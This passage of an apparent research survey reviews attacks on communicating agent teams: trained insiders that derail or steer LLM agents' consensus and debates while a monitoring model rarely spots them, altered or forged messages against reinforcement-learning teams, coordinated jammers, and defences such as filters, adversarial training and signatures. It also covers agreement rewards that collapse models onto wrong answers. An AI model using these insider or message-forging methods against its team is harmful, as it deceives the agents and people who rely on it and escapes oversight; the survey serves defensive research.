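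A dash means training did not converge. Recursive training, which alternates between training the team and training the attackers, did badly because a new attacker could find weaknesses that earlier ones had not used. AME relies on majorities among the messages, and ADMAC estimates how reliable each message is.

In the last task, k + t is three, so the procedure guarantees a strike only when all three agents are ready. Waiting exposes them to enemy fire, which probably explains the lower score.

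The comparison somewhat favours the procedure, because every task has one clear joint action and the attackers could change messages but not movements. Mao and colleagues also wrote their own version of AME and used only part of the published recursive method. They acknowledge that their procedure works only where the team has a specific target. The procedure's guarantee comes from replacing the learned protocol at the moment of decision, and does not cover the messages that agents use to decide where to go or whether they are ready.

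### Insiders among language-model agents

Teams of language models often fail to agree even without an attacker. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of 4 to 16 agents that had to agree on one of their initial numbers. Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without traitors succeeded. With the larger of two models, merely mentioning possible traitors in the prompt cut success from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. With real traitors present, groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid value. However, these traitors followed a prompt and had not learned from experience how their neighbours would respond.

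In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to use such knowledge. Three benign agents and the attacker start at random whole-number positions between 0 and 20. In each round, every agent sends a short message and picks a new position. The benign agents win if they all reach the same position within ten rounds. The benign agents ran on GPT-4o without training, and prompts made each one stubborn, suggestible or neutral.

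All the training was on the attacker's side. Sun and colleagues recorded 1,000 games in which the insider chose positions at random. They used these games to train a small neural network to predict each benign agent's next position from everyone's current positions and personalities. Its predictions were exactly right in 53 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the personality. The attacker then practised against this network, which takes much less computation than playing against real language models. It was rewarded while the benign agents stayed apart and penalised when they met. The trained policy chose a position, and a fixed template supplied the words.

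| Insider | Games that ended in agreement | Average length in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (an extra neutral agent instead) | 95% | 4.32 |
| Language model told to prevent agreement | 86% | 4.56 |
| Trained policy that knows the personalities | 83% | 4.91 |
| Trained policy that infers the personalities | 84% | 4.85 |

Each row covers 500 games, so chance could explain the gap between 86 and 83 per cent. The policy that knew the personalities beat the prompted insider in five of the ten mixes and did worse in the other five. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, the group agreed more often with this attacker (96 per cent) than without any (82 per cent). The study shows that an insider can disrupt agreement, but it gives little evidence that training made the insider more effective. Sun and colleagues did not test any defences.

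Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), from the same group, published stronger evidence six months later in *Persuasion from Within*. They let the insider learn its wording as well as its position, and replaced the small network with a language model that predicts the benign agents' full replies. The benign agents, which used a model other than GPT-4o, agreed in 45.8 per cent of games without an attack. Agreement fell to 32.4 per cent with a prompted insider, 23.2 per cent with one that learned only positions, and 14.0 per cent with one that learned both positions and wording.

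Ju and colleagues also tested whether an insider could steer a group. Three benign agents and the insider debated multiple-choice questions over three rounds, and the insider argued for a particular wrong answer. The benign agents' accuracy fell from 68.9 to 25.4 per cent. A language model that read the transcripts identified the insider in only 13.0 per cent of debates.

They then tested four defences. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement and the percentage of the benign agents' answers that were correct, both without and with the attack.

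| Defence | Agreement game | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 → 14.0 | 68.9 → 25.4 |
| Discarding extreme values | 45.8 → 23.3 | 68.4 → 46.1 |
| Filtering messages by confidence | 71.5 → 13.8 | 67.9 → 32.3 |
| Filtering messages by meaning | 25.1 → 13.7 | 68.3 → 36.8 |
| Training the benign agents against the insider | – | 71.3 → 68.8 |

The three filters are adapted from methods for handling Byzantine agents. They flag messages that stand out, but a persuasive argument does not have to stand out. For the last defence, Ju and colleagues instead changed what the benign agents had learned, by training them to prefer replies that matched the answer they had given when no insider was present. This also made them more resistant to an earlier persuasion attack, which cut accuracy to 42.8 per cent before the training but only to 68.1 per cent after it.

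The insider was not retrained against these hardened agents, so their resistance may not last. It is also unclear whether the defence would help in the agreement game. Agents in a debate can often keep their answers without harm, but agents at different positions have to move to agree, so training them to resist influence could itself prevent agreement, as the attacker intends.

The insider's place in the network also matters. In the agreement game, the attack had no effect when the insider could communicate with only one benign agent.

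### Agreement as a reward

A team can also reach a wrong agreement without any attacker if training rewards agreement itself. Researchers use this kind of reward when they have no answer key. A response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model is rewarded for matching the majority of its own sampled answers. It answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent. With enough samples, the majority is wrong, so correct responses earn nothing and training makes the wrong answer more common. If the percentages were reversed, the same reward would raise accuracy. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the model's most likely answer towards a probability of 1, whether or not it is correct.

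The clearest cases of collapse involve one model answering the same question repeatedly, with no messages between agents. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on the majority vote among its own answers to hard competition problems came to give almost the same answer every time, while its accuracy fell to zero. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes models that improve at first and then collapse, often until they give one answer to every problem. Harder questions carry more risk because the majority is wrong much more often on them (*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A collapsed model's reasoning may still look sound. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), one such model wrote largely orderly solutions but inserted the same kind of wrong final answer, which earned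 the reward.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority answer of other models helps somewhat. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares this reward with one for agreeing with itself, using a small model. Agreement with other models raised its accuracy on one mathematics test by 4.5 points, and agreement with itself raised it by 1.5, but both rewards slightly lowered its accuracy on two other tests. These models exchanged no messages either.

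In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a small model answered a question, read one another's reasoning and answered again. Training then favoured responses that matched the final majority. For the smallest model, on one set of school mathematics problems, the share of unanimous debates rose from 13.4 to 43.4 per cent and the accuracy of the majority answer from 49.6 to as much as 63.1 per cent. Training on the correct answers instead worked about equally well.

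These teams did not collapse, although the averages don't show how often they agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. One likely reason they didn't collapse is that Samanta and colleagues computed the majority answers before each round of training and kept them fixed during it. In the single-model collapses, the model's growing preference for a wrong answer kept feeding back into the majority. Samanta and colleagues warn that their method could amplify a model's existing biases.

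Debate can also spread errors among agents that have not been trained to agree. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one member of an untrained team found the right answer to 53.0 per cent of a set of hard problems, but the team's final answer was right for only 20.7 per cent. Rewarding agreement would reinforce the wrong answer in every such case. Rewarding evidence avoids this problem where someone can check the evidence. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to cut the rate at which two agents approved each other's work without checking it from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent.

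Samanta and colleagues' teams had no compromised agent. In a team of three, a compromised agent that persuades one other agent controls the majority answer, which is the answer that training rewards. Its influence could then last beyond the debate, because the other agents would have learned to give that answer without further persuasion.

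## Altered and forged messages after training

Even when they are not making joint decisions, agents in a trained team rely on learned messages about what their teammates have seen and where they are going. An attacker can alter these messages in transit or send forged ones from a hijacked agent. The listeners' policies are frozen, so a message that misleads them once will mislead them again in the same situation. The harm an attacker can do depends largely on what it knows about the team.

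### Attackers with full knowledge

Suppose a listener gives every action a score and takes the one with the highest. An attacker with a copy of the listener's network can compute how sensitive the scores are to each number in a message. If g is the lead of the best action over the runner-up, a small change δ to the message m alters g by about

∇g(m) · δ,

where the gradient ∇g(m) lists these sensitivities. A change that follows the gradient has the largest effect for its size. Random noise is much weaker because its effects mostly cancel out. In a message of n numbers, noise of the same size typically changes g by only 1/√n as much, which is about a sixth for the 32 numbers that Vindbjerg and colleagues' agents send.

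*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of an attack using altered messages. The agents were simulated vehicles that shared learned features from laser scans to detect objects. They were not trained by reinforcement learning, but the features are opaque vectors, similar to continuous messages in MARL. One vehicle in each group sent a slightly altered message, computed with full knowledge of the receiver's network. Random noise within the same limits had no effect. The table shows the receiver's detection score (average precision, out of 100) without and with the attack.

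| How the receiver combines messages | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.1 → 0.9 | 89.3 → 12.9 | 92.4 → 41.8 |
| Graph network that averages | 82.2 → 7.6 | 89.9 → 52.3 | 92.9 → 76.2 |
| Graph network that takes medians | 82.1 → 12.8 | 87.1 → 67.7 | 90.8 → 86.3 |

The attack did less harm as the number of honest vehicles grew. If a receiver averages N messages, changing one moves the average by 1/N as much. Medians gave more protection but, like trimmed averages, they discard honest information, which lowered performance by about two points with six vehicles and no attack.

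Adding senders helps against false messages only if the messages contain some of the same information, as they do when several vehicles see the same objects. In the prisoners' riddle, the light switch holds the only record of who has been in the room, so extra honest prisoners could not outvote a false bit.

### Why a changed action may do no harm

*Finding the Weakest Link*, by Standen, Kim and Szabo, distinguishes between an attack's success (the listener changes its action) and its impact (the team does worse). For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a false message that sends it right instead of left does no harm. An attack designed only to change actions tends to find such cases, because a listener is easiest to sway when it has little preference between actions.

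Standen, Kim and Szabo therefore designed attacks that also depended on how bad the new action would be by the listener's own estimates. They used the same information to choose which agent to target, which of its incoming messages to alter, and when.

One test shows how much the choice of victim and moment matters. Up to 20 cars shared their observations while crossing four junctions, and each could only stop or go. An attack using an earlier rule for choosing the victim and moment changed the victim's action on every attacked step, but raised the average number of collisions only from 0.14 to 0.17. One of the new attacks changed the action on 99 per cent of attacked steps and raised the average to 13.55. Both attacked about a quarter of all time steps. Since the cars had only two actions available, the difference must come mainly from which cars were attacked and when.

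The new methods made attacks more effective in half of the 30 scenarios. In 29 of the 30, choosing messages by their influence worked at least as well as choosing them at random.

Half of the scenarios used RIAL, the trial-and-error method from 2016, and these teams were much harder to disturb. At the four junctions, the average stayed at 0.16 collisions under the attack that had caused 13.55 before. In a navigation task, some attacks helped the team, and one raised its reward from 0.68 to 1.38. Standen, Kim and Szabo explain that these teams had settled on mediocre policies, so forcing an agent to change its action could improve the result.

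This is weak evidence that discrete protocols are safe. The valid messages were pairs such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at least 2 apart. The attacker could shift a message by at most 1, so it could produce values between valid messages but never turn one valid message into another. A receiver that rounded each message to the nearest valid one would undo any shift smaller than 1. Standen, Kim and Szabo suggest this defence, but point out that an attacker could still replace whole messages.

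### Attackers that know less

An attacker without the listener's network can train another network for the same task and use it to design messages. Tu and colleagues found that this alone barely worked, because separately trained networks develop different internal codes. With two vehicles, the detection score fell only from 82.2 to 81.3. It fell to 72.5 when the attacker also intercepted real messages and trained its network to produce similar ones, and to 7.6 when the attacker had full knowledge of the listener's network.

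An attacker can also learn by trial and error. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, hijacked one member of a trained team and gave it an extra policy that altered its outgoing messages. The agent otherwise acted normally. The researchers trained the extra policy on the negative of the team's reward, with a penalty for straying far from the original message. The attacker therefore gained from any loss to the team, unlike Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent, which misled others only when it gained from doing so.

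In a game where three predators hunt prey, the attack cut the team's return by 40 per cent, or by 33 per cent when failed catches carried a penalty. Early in the attacker's training, when its changes to the messages were little better than noise, the return hardly changed. In a traffic task with one junction, the success rate fell from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent. With four junctions, it fell from 94.9 to 88.8 per cent, a drop smaller than the margin of error.

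This attacker needs to practise against the team and know its reward. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) removes both requirements. Its attacker needs only a record of what the trained team's members observe, send and do. It trains a copy of each agent to imitate this behaviour, and infers the reward by assuming that a trained team mostly chooses actions with high reward, so actions the copies would rarely choose probably have low reward. The attacker then practises offline on the copies, where the team can't notice failed attempts, to learn which message changes lead them towards these low-reward actions. Finally, it makes those changes to the real team's messages in transit.

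Wu and colleagues tested the attack on small physical robots that exchanged 16-bit messages, and compared it with flipping the same number of bits at random. In a task where one robot tells another which coloured goal to reach, the average reward was −0.43 under the attack and −0.21 under random flips. In a task where robots that can't see their prey rely on others to locate it, the average reward was −0.71 under the attack and −0.18 under random flips. In simulations of this second task, the attacker flipped about 4 of the 48 incoming bits.

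In a third task, the robots could see nearby prey. Random flips made almost no difference in simulation, however many bits they changed, because the robots could use their own observations instead. The learned attack still worked. On the physical robots, the four individual rewards averaged −0.78 under the attack and −0.02 under random flips.

Wu and colleagues report a 201 per cent reduction in reward in the physical tests, but percentages mean little when the baseline is this close to zero. Each result averages only three episodes, and the tests included no defence.

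### Filters that detect and repair messages

Xue and colleagues built a filter with two parts. A detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious, and a reconstructor replaces suspicious messages with an estimate of the original. Both learned from examples in which the researchers knew which messages the attacker had altered. The reconstructor also trained on unaltered messages, so that it would do little damage if the detector flagged one by mistake.

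The filter worked well against the attacker it had trained on. The success rate at the single junction recovered from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and the predators' return came close to normal. The filter needed both parts, since performance stayed poor when Xue and colleagues replaced either one with random choices.

They then froze the filter and let the attacker resume training. The predators' return fell again, by about 30 per cent without the penalty for failed catches and 20 per cent with it, because the filter had learned to recognise one attacker's alterations rather than false messages in general.

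Filters that weight messages instead of accepting or rejecting them have the same problem. After the team has trained, ADMAC, from *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), trains a separate network on labelled examples to give low weights to messages that steer a listener away from its best action. ADMAC teams still lost much of their performance when Mao and colleagues trained attackers against the finished team.

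Retraining the team can also make a filter reject more honest messages, as happened with the one that Piazza and Behzadan built.

### Training filters and attackers together

A team can prepare for attackers that adapt by treating defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the team has two filters, the attacker has two attacks, and the team's return is as follows:

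| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10 | 4 |
| Filter B | 4 | 10 |

If the attacker knows that the team always uses filter A, it chooses attack 2 and the team earns 4. Always using filter B is no better. If the team randomly picks one of the two filters with equal odds in each episode, it earns 7 on average against either attack, even if the attacker knows the odds.

Xue and colleagues start with a few filters and attackers and build a table like this one from simulated episodes. They compute the best mixture for each side, train a new filter against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the filters' mixture, and add both to the table. They stop when new policies bring no improvement or when they reach a set number of rounds.

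The resulting mixture of filters improved expected return over a single filter by about 2 to 11 per cent in all six settings. These gains are modest. They also do not show how the mixture would perform in the worst case, because each new attacker comes from an imperfect search, and a better search might find a stronger one.

Tu and colleagues applied the same principle to the receivers, training them on messages that an attacker with full knowledge kept recomputing. In groups of four vehicles with one attacker, this raised the detection score from 52.3 to 90.0, about the same as without an attack. Protection was weaker when receivers faced more attackers than they had trained with. Against three attackers, receivers trained with one scored 75.3, compared with 88.5 for those trained with three. All these attackers could make only small changes, so the results do not extend to a hijacked agent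 that can send anything.

### Depending less on any one message

Another approach is to make the team rely less on each message. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* that learned communication often concentrates on a few links. In teams trained with the T2MAC method, 30 per cent of the links carried nearly 70 per cent of the traffic.

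The DMAC method trains an adversary to find the communication links whose loss would hurt the team most. The adversary's reward rises when the team's reward falls, but drops with every link it cuts. The team then retrains with those links cut and has to find other ways to share information. The table shows the success rates of T2MAC teams, in per cent. In every row except the first, the team is under attack by a sender that learned to minimise the team's reward.

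| Team | *StarCraft* | Navigation | Traffic | Predators and prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 81.2 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 88.6 |
| No defence | 27.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| Xue's zero-sum training | 33.2 | 39.8 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| AME | 37.6 | 42.4 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| DMAC | 60.4 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 66.3 |

DMAC trained the teams only on missing messages, yet it also helped against false ones. A team that can manage without a link also loses less when that link carries false messages. The retrained teams also did slightly better when there was no attack, so spreading out communication did not visibly hurt performance in these tasks.

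Replacing messages with random valid ones did almost as much harm as the learned attack, leaving undefended teams in *StarCraft* with a success rate of 32.1 per cent. Noise did little harm in Tu's and Xue's experiments because it changed the messages only slightly. Ma and colleagues call their learned attacker adaptive, but they do not make clear whether they trained a new one against each defence.

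Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, penalise dependence directly. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the return that i would lose if j chose its most harmful message. In practice, they train agent i on

r(m, a) + λ r(m*, a*),

where m and a are j's actual message and action, m* and a* are the most harmful ones it could choose for a single step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy that does well only when j is honest earns little from the second term.

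The test used three predators and one prey. A team trained in the ordinary way succeeded every time when its members cooperated, 84 per cent of the time without messages, and never when the agents had competing aims and kept communicating. With the penalty, the team succeeded every time in all three cases.

The penalty can reduce the reward when messages are honest. In another game, a blue agent and a red agent must both open their doors, and a message indicates to the blue agent whether the red one will cooperate. Without the penalty, the agents relied on the message and finished in two steps. With it, the blue agent learned to wait to see what the red agent did, which took three steps and halved the reward. When the message was misleading, the blue agent received a reward of 0.497 with the penalty and 0.368 without it. An agent trained with misleading messages received 0.499.

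Piazza and colleagues note that designers have to tune λ for each task, and that measuring each agent's power separately may miss the power of a coalition. The method also needs a task that agents can complete in more than one way, because the penalty can't create an alternative to relying on a team-mate's message.

### Comparing messages with predictions

A listener can also predict what a team-mate should be sending and distrust messages that differ. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, by Parada and Angeloudis, describes TrustCommNet, a system that does this for connected cars. Each car predicts every other car's message from that car's position and past behaviour. A second network compares the prediction with the message received and produces a trust score. If the score is too low, the car blocks the message and substitutes one based on the prediction and its own observations.

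Before the attack, every system tested succeeded in over 99 per cent of episodes. When one car began sending altered messages at an intersection, the success rates of two earlier communication methods fell to 34 and 52 per cent, but TrustCommNet's stayed at 99 per cent without any training on the attack. In a test with eight cars, five of them attackers, TrustCommNet still succeeded in 99.3 per cent of episodes.

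That last figure also suggests that the cars did not need much of what the messages contained. If a listener can predict a message well enough to replace it, the message adds little information. A message that does contain new information, such as the position of an obstacle that only the sender can see, differs from the prediction just as a false message would. A stricter threshold therefore blocks more false messages but also more useful ones. TrustCommNet also assumes that every car knows where the others are.

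Hu and colleagues use prediction to handle lost messages as well as false ones. Their module, Herald, learns how the agents' internal states normally change over time. It checks each incoming message against this pattern and then against the messages from other team-mates. Herald doesn't change the team's policies, so an operator can add it without retraining them. With 90 per cent of messages lost, teams in *StarCraft* kept 92.1 per cent of their normal win rate. But heavy losses make false messages harder to detect, because fewer accurate messages arrive for comparison.

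### Which defences faced an informed attacker

An attacker that knows a defence can look for messages that pass it. For example, it could keep each message close to what TrustCommNet predicts and mislead the listener gradually. The tests differ in whether the attacker could adapt to the defence.

| Defence | Did the attacker know the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers trained on altered messages (Tu and colleagues) | Yes, it had full knowledge of the receivers | Close to normal, for small changes and no more attackers than in training |
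| Single filter (Xue and colleagues) | It could practise against the frozen filter | Return fell by about 20 to 30 per cent |
| Filters and attackers trained together (Xue and colleagues) | Yes, during training | Return about 2 to 11 per cent better than with a single filter |
| DMAC (Ma and colleagues) | Unclear | Success rates of 60 to 70 per cent with T2MAC |
| Penalty on power (Piazza and colleagues) | No test against attacks computed from the network | Full success in the predator game with competing aims |
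| TrustCommNet (Parada and Angeloudis) | Its objective did not include passing the trust check | Success rates of 98 to 99 per cent |

Defences did best in the least demanding tests, except in the work of Tu and colleagues, whose attackers could make only small changes. TrustCommNet's 99 per cent and the filter's loss of 30 per cent are therefore weak evidence of which defence is stronger. Xue's filter also looked effective until the attacker trained against it.

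### What digital signatures settle

Cryptography can rule out some of these attacks. A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a single bit of the message changes, the check fails, and an attacker without the secret key has no practical way to produce a valid signature.

Ordinary error checks do not offer this protection. Hu and colleagues describe packets that carry an error-detecting code, which lets receivers discard damaged packets. The code involves no secret, so an attacker who rewrites a message can also recompute the code. Wu and colleagues suggest that a team could defend itself with a parity bit, which records whether a message contains an even or odd number of ones, but an attacker can flip two bits without changing the parity.

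Signing messages would stop the attacks of Wu and colleagues and of Standen, Kim and Szabo, which alter messages on their way from sender to listener. It would not stop the attacks of Xue and colleagues or of Parada and Angeloudis, because a hijacked agent signs its false messages with its own valid key. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent could also sign false messages this way.

An attacker can still record a signed message and send it again later, when it is no longer true, unless the signature also covers a time or a serial number. Signatures also don't prevent jamming, so the team must be able to cope with missing messages. Signatures can also be too long for teams that learned to communicate in very few bits. One widely used type takes 512 bits, 32 times the length of the messages that Wu's robots exchanged.

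Signatures can prove that a sender contradicted itself. In the generals' problem, agent A could not tell whether B had sent conflicting messages or C was lying about what B sent. If B signs its messages, C can't forge one, so two conflicting messages with B's signature prove that B sent both.

A signature cannot show that an authorised sender is telling the truth. To check that, a listener must understand the message and have something to compare it with. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first need by replacing learned codes with a structured format. It assigns a long vector to each object, attribute and value, and combines these vectors to express facts such as an enemy's position. Noise has little effect because the vectors are nearly unrelated to one another. A receiver can reverse the combination to recover each fact.

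An agent that can see the same enemy could then notice a false position. If only the sender can see the enemy, the listener can read the claim and confirm who made it, but cannot tell whether it is true.

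## Groups of agents that learn to attack together

Several attackers can divide the targets among themselves, attack at the same time, or make changes that have no effect alone but cause harm together. They may also do more damage than one attacker simply because there are more of them. An experiment on coordination therefore has to separate the effect of working together from the effect of numbers.

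### A test for coordination

Suppose a listener averages messages from four team-mates and makes a mistake if the average is off by 0.5 or more. An attacker has hijacked two of the team-mates. To avoid detection, each hijacked agent can shift its message by at most 1, and only once in a ten-step episode. A mistake does real damage in only one step, the critical step. One shift moves the average by at most 0.25, which is too little to cause a mistake, so both agents must shift their messages in the critical step. The table shows how often they succeed.

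| Hijacked agents | Critical step is always the same | It varies, and both can see it coming | It varies, and only one can see it coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained together, no messages | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Trained together, with messages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that trains alone never gets a reward from a shift, so its training doesn't favor one step over another. Agents that train together can learn when to act, but they must first act together at the critical step by chance. They need messages only in the last column, where one agent has information that the other lacks. Even there, they don't need a learned protocol, because whoever built the attack could give them a code with one symbol for each step.

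An experiment can separate these effects if it keeps the number of attackers and their total power fixed. Comparing attackers trained together with attackers trained separately shows the effect of joint training. Comparing jointly trained attackers with and without a communication channel shows the effect of communication, as long as those without a channel also trained without one. To show that a learned protocol helps, the experiment must also compare it with a code given to the attackers in advance.

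A harmless toy game in *MAPoRL* (2025) suggests that joint training can affect whether agents learn to collaborate. An agent trained with a fixed partner learned to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 70 per cent of the time. Two agents trained at the same time became more collaborative.

### When joint planning changes the attack

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares joint and separate attacks mathematically. Let Δ(a) be the rise in safety cost when the attacker makes several victims take the joint action a, and let Δᵢ(aᵢ) be the rise when it changes only victim i's action. The coupling between victims is

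Δ(a) − Σᵢ Δᵢ(aᵢ).

A separate attack chooses each aᵢ to maximise Δᵢ, while a joint attack chooses all the actions together to maximise Δ. The paper proves that the joint attack is strictly better when the coupling is positive.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof compares the joint attack with the sum of the separate effects. Suppose an attacker can make two cars brake, which does 1 unit of harm if only one car brakes and 5 if both do. The separate effects add up to 2, but two separately planned attacks would together do 5 units of harm, the same as a joint attack. Joint planning helps the attacker only if it leads to different actions. For example, if swerving did no harm when one car swerved but 10 units when both did, an attacker planning for each car separately would choose braking, while one planning for both together would choose swerving.

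### Several jammers against one radio link

Dong, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications*, trained a group of jammers to disrupt one sender and one receiver that used five radio channels. At each step, every jammer chose a channel and one of four power levels, including zero. Each jammer's reward was the link capacity lost to the jammers' combined interference, minus a penalty for the power it used.

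The jammers learned at the same time, each with its own network and record of experience, and exchanged no messages. Each observed only the link's signal quality at the previous step. In practice only the receiver knows this value exactly, but success rates hardly changed when the jammers trained on a version that ignored random fading.

The table compares the group with a single learning attacker that had the same total power and could jam several channels at once. It gives the percentage of steps in which signal quality fell below half its undisturbed level.

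| Sender's behaviour | Sender uses one channel at a time: single attacker → group | Sender uses two channels: single attacker → group |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on its channels | 90.7 → 94.1 | 90.1 → 92.7 |
| Sweeps through the channels in order | 72.5 → 79.1 | 77.2 → 84.5 |
| Switches abruptly | 82.4 → 93.2 | 87.4 → 94.4 |
| Moves irregularly | 66.6 → 75.3 | 72.5 → 81.5 |

The group did better in every case, by about 3 to 11 points. All the jammers observe the same signal, so a single attacker that controls several channels could in principle do anything the group does. The group probably did better because it had an easier learning problem. With 15 channels and five power levels, an attacker that picks four channels at once has about 31.6 million options, while each of four separate jammers has 75. Against the sender that never moved, all the learning attackers eventually reached the best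 possible result, but the group reached it sooner.

Dong and colleagues describe the jammers' behaviour as implicit collaboration, but they did not test jammers that had trained separately or jammers that could communicate. The study therefore shows that splitting up an attack makes it easier to learn, but not that the jammers coordinated.

### Dividing a limited budget

Attackers may also have limited resources, and some targets may take more resources to attack than others. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) computed the best way for two attackers to divide such resources between two victims. The victims moved among three locations for five steps. A successful attack gave a victim a false location, and the victim then chose the best move for that location.

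The method works backwards from the last step. For every possible situation, it finds the joint attack that leaves the victims with the least expected reward from then on. It requires knowledge of the victims' policies and how their moves turn out. The attackers do not learn or send each other messages, because one central calculation determines both of their actions.

In one version, each attacker had a budget of 10 for the whole game. The best attack cut the victims' reward to 51 per cent of normal, while a random attack cut it to about 84 per cent. One attacker's budget was enough to attack both victims at every step, so this was a weak test of how to divide a scarce budget.

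In the other version, each attacker received a small new budget at each step, and the amount needed to deceive a victim rose with the cube of its distance from the attacker. Deceiving a victim right next to an attacker took almost none of the budget, so the attacker could use nearly all of it on the other victim. The random attack used each attacker's whole budget on a single victim. The best attack left the victims with 28 per cent of their normal reward, compared with about 54 per cent under the random attack.

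These results show how much careful allocation can add, but not what the attackers gain by planning together, because Lu, Liu and colleagues did not test attackers that each made the best use of their own budget. The victims also moved and earned rewards independently, so a joint attack had no coupling between them to exploit.

### A population of attackers that hardens a team

A team of N agents that can all message one another has N(N − 1) links, which is 110 links for 11 agents. A single network that attacks all the links has to choose a change for each one at every step.

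*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides this job among virtual attackers, one for each sender. In a team of 11, each attacker alters only ten messages. It bases its changes, which are limited in size, on what its sender observes. All the attackers receive the same reward, the negative of the team's reward. They never send messages to each other, but during training a shared critic estimates the combined effect of their changes.

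One of the tasks was a *StarCraft* battle in which a scout finds the enemy and two fighters have to reach it. Some attackers learned to alter the scout's messages so that both fighters went to the wrong place. In this task and one other, a group of virtual attackers did more damage than a single network after the same amount of training. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the virtual attackers learned to cooperate. But they did not compare the group with virtual attackers that had trained separately, so easier learning could also explain the result, as in the jamming study.

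MA3C uses these attackers to make a team more robust. It keeps a population of 20 attacker groups. At intervals it selects a quarter of them and trains them further against the current team. It then uses another network to summarise how the team behaves under each attack. If the team behaves differently enough under a newly trained group's attack than under the existing groups' attacks, the new group replaces the oldest one in the population. Otherwise, MA3C keeps the stronger of the new group and the existing group it most resembles. The team trains against a randomly chosen group in each episode.

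The table shows success rates in per cent from Yuan and colleagues. In every row except the first, the team faces newly trained attackers it has not met before.

| How the team trained | Reaching a goal together (three corridors) | *StarCraft*, 3 units | *StarCraft*, 11 units | Lifting gold together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, no attack | 100 | 81 | 63 | 88 |
| Normally | 0 | 26 | 57 | 38 |
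| With random noise | 13 | 51 | 54 | 41 |
| Against one attacker group and its earlier versions | 88 | 28 | 61 | 81 |
| Against a population with no diversity rule | 96 | 54 | 61 | 68 |
| MA3C | 98 | 67 | 62 | 81 |

Training with noise gave little protection against learned attacks in the corridor and gold tasks. Training against a diverse population of attacker groups clearly helped in the smaller *StarCraft* battle, but training against a single group worked just as well in the gold task. The larger battle is a weak test of all the methods, because the attack hardly affected even the undefended team. MA3C barely reduced the teams' performance when nobody attacked.

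### Newer experiments and forecasts

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that forces one agent to take the action that looks worst for the team, then does the same to the agents that would come to its aid, for example by healing or guarding it. To identify these helpers, the attack computes how each agent's action values would shift to make up for the loss, and picks the agents with the largest shifts. It uses a model that predicts future steps to choose when to begin.

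Teams that had trained against attacks on one agent at a time performed poorly against the new attack. They had learned to compensate for a disabled team-mate, and the new attack disabled the agents that were compensating. Training against it made teams more robust. However, one program plans the whole attack, and it changes actions rather than messages. An attacker might be able to do the same with messages, by falsifying one report and then the reports that would correct it, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

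"Joint attack" can also mean that one attacker combines several methods. In *SAJA* (2025), changing both what agents observed and what they did caused more harm than either change alone.

In recent work on drones and radio swarms, the agents that learn together are usually the defenders. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains transmitters as a team to avoid jammers that react to their signals. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks* (2025) also trains drones together, but against jammers that stay in one place and transmit at constant power.

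Groups of agents that learn to attack drone teams together are still mostly a forecast. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that such attackers could make small, plausible-looking changes while a team is replanning or handing over tasks. Because distributed teams are built to tolerate small disagreements, these changes might go unnoticed until the team suddenly stops working together. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise say their work on coordinated attacks anticipates threats that are "not yet widely observed in practice".

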